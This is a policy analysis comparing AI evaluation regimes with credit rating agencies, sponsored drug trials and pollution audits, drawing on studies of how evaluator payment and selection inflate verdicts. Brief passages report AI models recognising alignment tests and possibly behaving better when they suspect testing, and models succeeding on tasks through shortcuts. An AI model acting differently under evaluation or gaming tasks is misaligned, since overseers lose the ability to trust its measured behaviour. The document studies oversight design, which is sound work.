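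Opening the list did little to reduce the incumbents' dominance. The three original agencies had 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025). They also earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023. Government bonds, which make up about three-quarters of all ratings, account for much of this dominance, and the newer agencies have a larger share of the ratings when those bonds are excluded.

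| Agency | Share of all ratings, end of 2023 | Share excluding government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 49.96% | 32.8% |
| Moody's | 31.73% | 25.8% |
| Fitch | 12.46% | 20.0% |
| The other seven together | 5.85% | 21.4% |

Newcomers have done best in specialised fields. A.M. Best, for example, has more ratings of insurers than any other agency. In other fields, investors' own rules can exclude newcomers that the SEC has approved. According to an opinion piece in the newsletter Open Banker, California's public pension fund accepts only the big three in several of its investment programmes.

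The yearly examinations do find problems. In the 2024 round, SEC staff found that an analyst at one of the big three had voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales had discussed the need to change numerous ratings with an analyst. The SEC can object to how an agency reached a particular rating, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

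### What a regulatory licence does to effort

The legal scholar Frank Partnoy gave the idea of a regulatory licence its best-known form in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). The value of a rating to the client can be written as

value = I(e) + R,

where I(e) is the value of the information in the rating, which rises with the agency's effort e, and R is the value that comes from the rule. In Partnoy's view, agencies with such a licence "no longer need to generate valuable information" to stay in business. In a later statement to the SEC, Partnoy described the agencies' errors as symptoms and overdependence on ratings as the disease.

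The equation alone doesn't quite prove this. If every rating earned the same R however the agency behaved, an extra hour of analysis would still add as much to I(e), so the agency would have the same reason to do it. R is harmful partly because it keeps a careless agency in business after investors have stopped learning anything from its ratings, especially when newcomers can't sell the same licence. It also rewards leniency, because a client usually gets R only from a favourable rating, so a lenient agency has more of it to sell.

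Suppose an agency could rate 100 bonds, of which 60 deserve a high rating. If it is careful, it spends $200,000 on analysis and gives 60 high ratings, each worth $10,000 for its information. If it is lenient, it spends nothing and rates all 100 bonds highly, and its ratings tell investors nothing. Assume that the agency collects the full value of each high rating. In thousands of dollars, its profits are

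careful: 60 × (10 + R) − 200 = 400 + 60R

lenient: 100 × R.

With no regulatory licence, being careful earns $400,000 and being lenient earns nothing. Once R passes $10,000 a rating, being lenient earns more.

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) reaches a similar result with a full economic model. In the model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the volume of those securities. Ratings may become more or less informative, depending on factors such as how complex the securities are and what alternatives issuers have. But if the legal advantage is large enough, the agency stops collecting information and sells high ratings.

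The theory therefore implies that a legal privilege is dangerous when R is large and doesn't depend on the evaluator's accuracy. A small R may do little harm, and R could even encourage effort if evaluators lost it when their verdicts proved wrong. Connecticut's courtroom benefit for verified AI models is mostly independent of accuracy, though it is probably small for now.

### What happened when ratings gained legal force

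Kisgen and Strahan measured R using the SEC's recognition of DBRS in February 2003, which gave the agency's existing ratings legal force without changing them. They studied only bonds that DBRS had already rated and held those ratings at their January levels, so new information about the companies could not explain the result. By the end of the year, the yield on a company's bonds had fallen by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which DBRS had rated it above the other agencies, relative to companies that DBRS had rated the same as the others. On $500 million of debt, that is worth almost $2 million a year. The fall was about 0.54 points near the investment-grade line, where most of the rules apply.

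Companies that DBRS had rated worse than the other agencies did not have to pay more to borrow after it was recognised, as they should have if recognition had simply made investors trust DBRS more. This is because many rules count a bond's best rating, or sometimes its second best, so a rating from a newly recognised agency could help a company but not hurt it.

This shows that legal recognition is valuable, but not that it corrupts the agency that gets it. DBRS may even have become stricter. Before 2003 it tended to rate large bond issues and high-yield bonds more generously than its rivals did, perhaps to win business, but this tendency then disappeared. Kisgen and Strahan call this interpretation more speculative, but it counts against the simplest version of Partnoy's theory. A newcomer with a reputation to build may behave differently from an incumbent with established clients.

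Behr and colleagues studied Moody's, an incumbent, by comparing the ratings it had in place at the end of May 1975, just before the SEC's rule, with those it gave new bonds between July 1975 and December 1978. If its standards had stayed the same, bonds with the same rating, such as Baa, should have been about equally likely to default in both groups.

By the end of 1987, 2.18% of the earlier bonds had defaulted. The rate for the later bonds was 4.28 percentage points higher, even though they had had less time to default. The gap shrank somewhat when the researchers compared bonds with the same rating, but it remained clear. When they instead followed every bond for ten years, the gap was between 5.3 and 5.8 points.

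Companies rated Baa, just above the investment-grade line, had the most to gain from a generous rating. The 2018 published version of *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* reports that companies first rated Baa after the rule were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than those rated Baa before it. Judging by the statistical method, this probably means 19 percentage points. The working paper put the difference at 8% for investment-grade bonds as a whole.

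Moody's could still tell better companies from worse ones even as its standard slipped. In both periods, lower-rated bonds defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. An AI evaluator could likewise rank models correctly but pass too many of them, which would matter a great deal if a model's legal treatment depended only on whether it passed.

The gap in defaults was also larger among small companies. Behr and colleagues suggest that a small company's collapse attracts less attention and so harms the agency's reputation less. If they are right, concern for its reputation still restrained Moody's when it rated larger companies.

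The researchers also checked other explanations. Moody's had begun charging borrowers five years earlier, so the change in who paid doesn't coincide with the drop in quality. The recession of 1981–82 hit both groups of bonds. When the researchers tested other years as the rule's start date, the effect didn't appear.

Even so, this is one before-and-after comparison at one agency. The earlier bonds had already survived for some time by May 1975, while the later ones were new, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the ratings don't capture. The SEC also gave ratings more legal force at the same time as it limited who could supply them, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. That is a serious gap for AI policy, because a law could give evaluators' verdicts legal force without limiting the number of evaluators.

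Who pays the evaluator also seems to matter. Behr and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bruno and others, which found that ratings from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid, didn't get worse after the SEC recognised it. Legal privilege may do most of its harm when the party being judged pays the evaluator.

### Whether more agencies meant better ratings

Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that competition lowered standards among credit rating agencies, which suggests that opening a closed list of evaluators may not raise them. Fitch had long been a distant third to Moody's and S&P, but it grew quickly from the 1990s, and faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, Moody's and S&P gave more favourable ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to bond yields and became worse at predicting defaults. The likely reason is that an agency protects its reputation for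 the sake of future profits, which competition reduces.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined this result. The industries where Fitch gained market share may have differed from others in ways that also affected ratings. Once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. That weakens the claim that competition inflates ratings, but it gives little reason to add more agencies.

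The best evidence that a newcomer can raise standards comes from insurance. A.M. Best was almost the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P required more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar rating. The insurers that still hired S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. A strong insurer in a broad grade looks the same as weaker insurers in that grade, and a stricter second rating let it show that it was stronger.

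These results may differ because the clients wanted different things. An insurer's customers want to know whether it can pay their claims, so a strict rating helps it sell policies. A company at the edge of investment grade needs a rating high enough to qualify. Kisgen and Strahan cite work by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, who found that companies were more likely to have a Fitch rating, in effect as a tie-break, when Moody's and S&P had put them on opposite sides of the investment-grade boundary. A good Fitch rating was associated with lower yields only for bonds near that boundary.

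None of these studies directly tests whether clients' motives explain the difference, since they cover different markets and periods, but the explanation fits all of them fairly well. It suggests that AI evaluators will compete by being strict only if somebody besides the developer reads their reports.

### The arithmetic of shopping

Clients who can choose among results will get inflated ones even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each agency rates a company correctly on average, but with random errors whose standard deviation is one notch. The errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve. If a company collects ratings from n agencies and uses only the best, its rating is too high on average by

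bias = E[max(ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ)],

where εᵢ is agency i's error. With one agency the bias is zero. With two it is 0.56 notches, with three 0.85, and with five 1.16. No agency has done anything wrong, and adding agencies makes the problem worse. With five to choose from, a typical company one notch below investment grade would end up above the line.

The bias is smaller if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the bias with three agencies from 0.85 to 0.60. For AI, using evaluators who think alike would be a poor remedy. A developer would gain less from shopping among them, but they would also overlook the same failure modes.

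Publishing every rating removes the effect of selection. A reader who sees all three ratings can average them, and the average has no bias. Each additional honest agency then makes the average more accurate. Its standard deviation is 1/√3, or about 0.58 notches, with three ratings and 0.45 with five. An AI evaluation also produces a list of faults. A reader would want to combine these lists, because averaging could hide a dangerous fault that only one evaluator found.

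For this to work, publication has to include the ratings that a client commissioned and then dropped. For AI, that would mean publishing every evaluation a developer started, whether or not it liked the result. The legal rule also has to change, because if the law counts only the best rating, a company can still exploit the most generous agency even if every rating is published. Counting the middle of three ratings instead makes the average bias zero.

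Publication doesn't stop an agency from raising all its ratings slightly to attract clients. Some reformers would therefore assign agencies to clients at random.

American insurers increasingly buy debt with private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or to particular investors. These ratings can still reduce the capital an insurer has to hold. In 2024, private ratings made up 42% of the 19,443 securities filings that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) reviewed, up from 25% the year before, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

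The evidence is unsettled on whether the smaller agencies are winning this business by giving generous ratings. A 2024 NAIC study appeared to show that they were, but the NAIC later withdrew it, according to a news report reproduced in a document from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Fitch, which competes with those agencies, had cited the study against them and stood by its criticism.

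In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure for replacing a rating with its own assessment when the rating doesn't seem a reasonable measure of risk. This directly addresses the problem Partnoy described, because a rating that the NAIC rejects loses its regulatory effect. The procedure requires a regulator with enough expertise to second-guess the agencies, and the law bars the SEC from second-guessing them.

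### Where AI evaluation differs

Economists could study credit ratings because bonds default often enough to measure and defaults are public. A researcher needs about 350 bonds in each group, followed for several years, to detect a rise in the default rate from 2.18% to 6.46% by the usual statistical standards. There are so few frontier AI developers and, with luck, there will be no catastrophes, so nobody could detect a similar decline in an AI evaluator's standards by counting failures.

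Investors who distrust a bond's rating can demand a higher yield, and anyone can compare the yield with the rating. No market prices the risk that an AI model helps someone make a virus, so there is no similar check on an evaluator's judgment of that risk. A bond also stays the same for years, while a developer may replace a model before anyone learns whether the evaluator was right about it.

These differences probably make a regulatory licence more dangerous in AI. Moody's seems to have been more careful where a mistake would have been easy to notice, and an AI evaluator's worst mistakes may go unnoticed until it is too late. But few AI verdicts have an R close to that of an investment-grade rating. That would change if developers needed a private evaluator's approval before releasing a model.

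The comparison with credit ratings is closer for failures that happen often, such as jailbreaks and leaks of private data. A regulator could count how many occurred in models that each evaluator had passed, and tie the evaluator's legal privileges to that record. An evaluator that predicts jailbreaks well may still be bad at judging whether people could lose control of a model, so the record would cover only part of its work.

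The small number of frontier developers would also make it hard to copy the SEC rule that bars a rating agency from rating any client that provides 10% or more of its yearly revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from this rule after one client had asked for an unusually large number of ratings.

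## What clinical trials show about tests paid for by the sponsor

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company usually designs and pays for trials in patients, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug. Companies that pay for credit ratings have less control because they don't usually design the rating method. Researchers have compared thousands of drug trials by who paid for them. There is no similar body of evidence for AI evaluations yet, although AI developers control many of the same choices.

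### How a company commissions a trial

The company paying for a trial decides what the trial will test and which patients can take part. It picks the comparator, which is what the control group gets, such as a placebo or a rival's drug. It also sets the doses, chooses the outcome that will count as success, and often hires a contractor to run the trial.

The FDA sees much more of a sponsor's testing than other outsiders do. Turner, Matthews and colleagues explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) that a company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application. The company must set its methods in advance in a protocol and report the results those methods produced. It also gives the FDA the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves.

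Each of the company's choices can favour its drug without anybody falsifying a result. Most of them have a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Choice | How it can favour a drug company | How it could favour an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Studying a side effect that its drug is known to avoid | Commissioning tests only of risks it already handles well |
| Patients or prompts | Including patients whom the rival drug has already failed to help | Supplying malicious prompts that its filters already catch |
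| Comparator | Using a placebo instead of the best rival drug | Comparing a model's dangers with those of its last model, not with having no AI help |
| Dose or effort | Giving the rival drug at a poor dose | Giving testers too few tokens or days to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Outcome | Highlighting whichever measure looks best | Reporting average refusals but not the worst failures |
| Contractor | Hiring the firm that runs the trial | Hiring the evaluator |
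| Disclosure | Publishing less than the FDA has seen | Publishing less than a trusted evaluator has seen |

A drug company wants its product to score well, whereas an AI developer usually wants its model to score badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Models do better at hacking exercises when they can use more tokens, so a developer that insisted on a low token limit could make its model look safer even if the testers were honest.

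The choice of comparator is also a common problem. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of trials that drug companies funded. Most of these trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show whether a rival's drug works better.

### How often the sponsor gets good news

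The main summary of this evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research. It updated an earlier version and combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

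Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies found this, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

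Lundh and colleagues checked whether the sponsored studies were of lower quality. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard criteria for a trial, which include whether the researchers assigned patients at random, hid the next assignment from the staff recruiting them, followed patients to the end and reported all the planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The usual quality checks therefore don't explain the gap. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases", according to Medical Xpress (2017).

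A government that licensed AI evaluators based on the quality of their methods could have the same problem, because an inspector might confirm that an evaluator ran every test properly without asking who chose the tests.

The gap may arise because companies pay for trials mainly when earlier research suggests that a drug will work, in which case more of their trials would succeed even without any bias. This explanation is less convincing when companies test their drugs against each other's. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but a comparison of existing studies can't quite prove that, whereas an experiment that varied who paid could.

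### When every company's drug wins

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined the abstracts of 30 trials that compared newer drugs for schizophrenia and were funded by the maker of one of them. The researchers replaced the drugs' names with letters and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug had done better in each trial. They agreed every time, and the sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30.

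Trials comparing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions about which was better, depending on which company had paid, so the conclusions could not all have been right.

Doses may explain some of this. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses added side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while competitors consistently gave more, sometimes allowing up to 12 mg. Trials of olanzapine often capped the dose at 15 mg, which ruled out the drug's most effective dose of 20 mg. Some researchers also called a drug equivalent to its rival even if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. Reports often described favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end.

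Heres and colleagues called their explanation speculative, because nobody had repeated the trials with fairer doses. They thought most of the problems were subtle and didn't accuse the companies of deliberately misleading anyone. They also found that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones. The nine independent trials in their sample had between 9 and 113 patients per group. Banning developers from paying for evaluations could similarly leave AI evaluators with too little money to find much, unless somebody else paid.

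One proposed remedy is to ask the maker of the rival drug to suggest its dose. An evaluator comparing two AI models could likewise ask each developer how to get the best performance from its model. For tests of dangerous abilities, somebody who doesn't benefit from a low score should set the token budget.

### What the FDA knew and what doctors read

A regulator can get all the evidence and still leave the public with a false picture. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients and looked for the matching journal articles. They classed a trial as questionable if, for example, the drug missed the trial's main goal but did well on several secondary ones.

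| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials appeared positive, or 94%. Unpublished trials account for about half of the difference. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37 of them, or 73%, would have looked positive. The rest of the difference comes from the 11 misleading articles, which highlighted a different, favourable result when the drug had failed on the main outcome in the trial's protocol. Nine of them left out the original outcome altogether.

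The drugs also looked more effective in the journals, where their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. They still worked better than a placebo on average, so approving them may well have been right. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

Nothing in this comparison suggests that the FDA misjudged the trials. Its reviews weren't strictly secret either. Turner's team found the newer ones on its website and got the older ones from colleagues who had made freedom of information requests. But most doctors learn about drugs from journals, and few would go to this trouble.

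A law that named one excellent AI evaluator could have the same result. The evaluator might see every test and judge the model correctly, while customers and other researchers saw only what the developer had published. Developers already have some control over what others see, and Anthropic used it to redact evidence from METR's assessment.

Medicine's main remedy has been trial registration. Before a trial starts, the company lists it in a public register with the main outcome it will measure, so outsiders can notice if the company never reports the trial or changes the outcome. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors said its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 American law required companies to register many trials and report basic results.

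Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven (47%) accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six never appeared in a journal, and five of those were trials of vilazodone. The remaining two appeared only in a combined paper, which handled patients who dropped out differently and reported a positive result.

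The journals had overstated the average effect by 0.10 standard deviations, and this fell to 0.05. The overstatement almost disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think the new rules probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement has been weak, and more than $5 billion in fines for missing results remains uncollected.

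A register of AI evaluations could list the model version, the tests, the token budget and the result that would count as alarming before testing began. CAISI did part of this when it fixed its list of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But registration wouldn't have prevented the poorly chosen doses that Heres and colleagues found, because a company can register an unfair comparison.

### Two teams with Medtronic's data

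A regulator or a university can also give the same data to a second team. The clearest example is Infuse, a bone-growth protein that Medtronic sells for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the spine. Medtronic funded the 13 original studies, which left out adverse events that emerged after investigations by journalists, Congress and a journal editor. Medtronic then paid Yale University $2.5 million to set up an independent review of its data, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Independent reviews find less benefit, more harm than first reported* (2013).

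Yale invited applications and chose two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) reports that both teams got the same patient-level data from 17 trials and the same aims, funding and time. The teams couldn't discuss their work with each other, and they sent questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at Yale, though a Medtronic representative commented on the drafts. Several of the paper's authors had taken part in the project, so they had some interest in showing that it was worthwhile.

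The two teams differed on several details, but both thought Infuse had little or no benefit that patients would notice, and neither could rule out a higher risk of cancer.

| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Combined different types of operation | Analysed the two best-studied types separately |
| Successful fusion after two years | 12% more likely with Infuse | No statistically significant difference |
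| Relative risk of cancer after two years | Not reported | 3.45 (interval 1.98 to 6.00) |
| Relative risk of cancer after up to four years | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |
| Advice | Explain the small benefits and possible harms to patients | Hard to identify any clear use for Infuse |

The disagreement about fusion was partly statistical. For one type of operation, Oregon's estimate of the benefit was about as large as York's overall estimate, but it rested on fewer patients, so chance could more easily explain it. Both approaches were defensible, because York's had more statistical power and Oregon's allowed for real differences between operations.

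York's report didn't include the two-year cancer figure, which needs caution because there were few cases and they involved different kinds of cancer. A surgeon who read only Oregon's report might have missed the evidence of better fusion, which could matter for a patient whose bones were unlikely to join. *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (Simmonds, Brown and Heirs, 2013), York's own account, also reported more pain shortly after surgery with Infuse.

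Christine Laine edited the journal that published both reviews. According to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013), she thought the teams' broad agreement should temper enthusiasm for the product, and that having different scientists study the same data added something beyond replication.

The teams worked almost entirely from trials that Medtronic had sponsored, so they couldn't identify harms that nobody had recorded. An AI evaluator that only reviews a developer's test results has the same limitation. It could add more if it also had the right to run new tests, though how much more depends on how much its findings overlap with the first evaluator's.

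### The reanalysis of Study 329

A second team contradicted the sponsor's published conclusion about Study 329. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* reports that 275 patients took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The trial's 2001 paper concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

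*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using formerly confidential company documents. According to Applied Clinical Trials, it found that neither drug worked better than a placebo and that both caused a clinically significant increase in harms.

Part of the difference came from reading the original case forms, which the team had for 34% of the patients. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that these forms allowed the team to reclassify some events, such as cases labelled "mood lability" that it considered suicidality. Reclassifying events takes judgement, and the team didn't check the forms for every patient. But its conclusion that the drugs didn't work doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the harms.

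AI evaluators can make similar discoveries by reading transcripts instead of relying on scores. METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after reviewers excluded the successes that used a shortcut. An outsider who saw only the final scores couldn't have made that correction.

The FDA had warned about paroxetine's risks for young people more than a decade before the reanalysis, so the regulator again knew something a reader of the original paper wouldn't have learned. The journal didn't attach an expression of concern to the paper until September 30, 2025, after a critic sued over it. A judge later dismissed the lawsuit, according to Gizmodo. A correction that took 24 years would be useless for an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

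### Why a model is harder to test than a drug

In a clinical trial, researchers can assign similar patients at random to a drug or a placebo, and the drug stays the same throughout. But an AI developer may change its model or filters during an evaluation or soon after. A second evaluator who gets a different result then can't easily tell whether the first made a mistake or tested a different system.

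Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 often recognised Apollo Research's alignment test. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, two honest evaluators could reach the same wrong conclusion. Registering their methods beforehand wouldn't help, and might make the problem worse if the published details ended up in the model's training data.

AI tests are easier to repeat than clinical trials. Nobody could run Study 329 again on the same adolescents, but a second evaluator could give an identical copy of a model the same task a thousand times. The developer would have to keep the tested version, with its settings and safeguards, and let the second evaluator use it.

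Drug companies both pay for trials and design them, so the evidence from medicine also combines two kinds of influence. METR and the UK AI Security Institute don't take fees from the developers they test, but developers still influence what these evaluators can see and for how long. The Cochrane review can't show how much bias would remain if a company controlled a trial's design but not its funding.

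Nobody has measured sponsorship bias in AI evaluation on a similar scale. If half of independent evaluations were favourable, researchers would need about 210 independent and 210 developer-funded evaluations to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a bias as large as the one in the Cochrane review. They would also need to know about evaluations that developers never published. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA kept a record of them.

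## What happens when someone else picks and pays the evaluator

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, varied who chose and paid pollution auditors, which the comparisons of drug trials couldn't do. It is the best evidence for the view that who chooses and pays an evaluator matters more than how many evaluators there are.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that a Gujarat court created in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

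The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Auditors had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

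The experiment covered the 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned half of the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
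| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Surprise repeats of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the repeat readings, or back-checks. They usually arrived about 10 days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges had no clients to protect, because the rules didn't let them audit these plants. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked some plants under the old rules so the researchers could compare the two systems.

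Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but only 41% met it in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors. But some auditors still cheated under the new rules, where 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

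About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over, it did so in under 10%. Better audits of AI developers would probably also change little unless somebody acted on the results.

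### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced all the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or the reward for accuracy.

The reward for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

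Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. And an auditor the regulator assigns can't do the job if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. Proposals for AI usually have developers pay into a common fund instead. That might work just as well, but the experiment didn't test it. Two years may also be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the colleges that checked them.

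### More rivals and more passes in New York

In New York State, drivers choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price, but garages could still compete by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that lost a driver also lost years of profitable repair work.

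Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival may have had about three times as much effect. The researchers estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes.

Several comparisons suggest that stations in dense neighbourhoods were more lenient because they competed for customers, though these neighbourhoods might differ in other ways. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when they had more stations nearby. Competition also didn't raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. It had a much larger effect on cars built in 2000 or earlier, for which the rules made cheating easier. Bennett and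 colleagues still caution that they can't prove cause and effect, since stations choose where to open.

In 2010 the state also conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This enforcement did not eliminate the effect of competition.

At first sight the two studies seem to disagree about whether it is safe to have many evaluators. Having more of them went with worse tests in New York, whereas Gujarat got more honest reports from a market with 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. The difference is who chose. Suppose that one evaluator in ten is lenient and that clients can find out which. If a client can choose from n evaluators, the chance that at least one of them is lenient is

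1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 41% for five evaluators and 65% for ten. If a regulator draws one evaluator at random, the client's chance of getting a lenient one is 10%, however many there are.

A short list of AI evaluators is therefore a poor substitute for taking the choice away from developers. Connecticut's limit of five approved organizations would still leave developers plenty of room to shop around. But neither study varied the number of evaluators while someone else chose among them, so they don't show that the number is unimportant. Both studies also concern tests with a known right answer. A second emissions test mostly confirms or contradicts the first, whereas a second AI evaluator might look for a different kind of failure.

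### The ratings board that the SEC did not create

The United States came close to assigning credit raters in a similar way. In May 2010 the Senate passed a proposal by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, for a board that would choose which agency gave the first rating to each new structured finance product, such as a mortgage-backed security. DBRS, a smaller rating agency, opposed the plan and described the agencies that would have qualified as an "elite cadre".

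The final version of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study assigned credit ratings first. The SEC then had to stop issuers from choosing their initial raters, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". It had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one. The three largest agencies had issued about 94% of the ratings in this market, according to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). A lottery among qualified agencies might therefore have changed the market considerably.

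In December 2012, the SEC's staff reported that random assignment could reduce the conflict of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). But they also found a serious gap in the plan, because an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could keep shopping by hiring another agency to provide an additional one. The staff also worried that some agencies might not apply to join the scheme.

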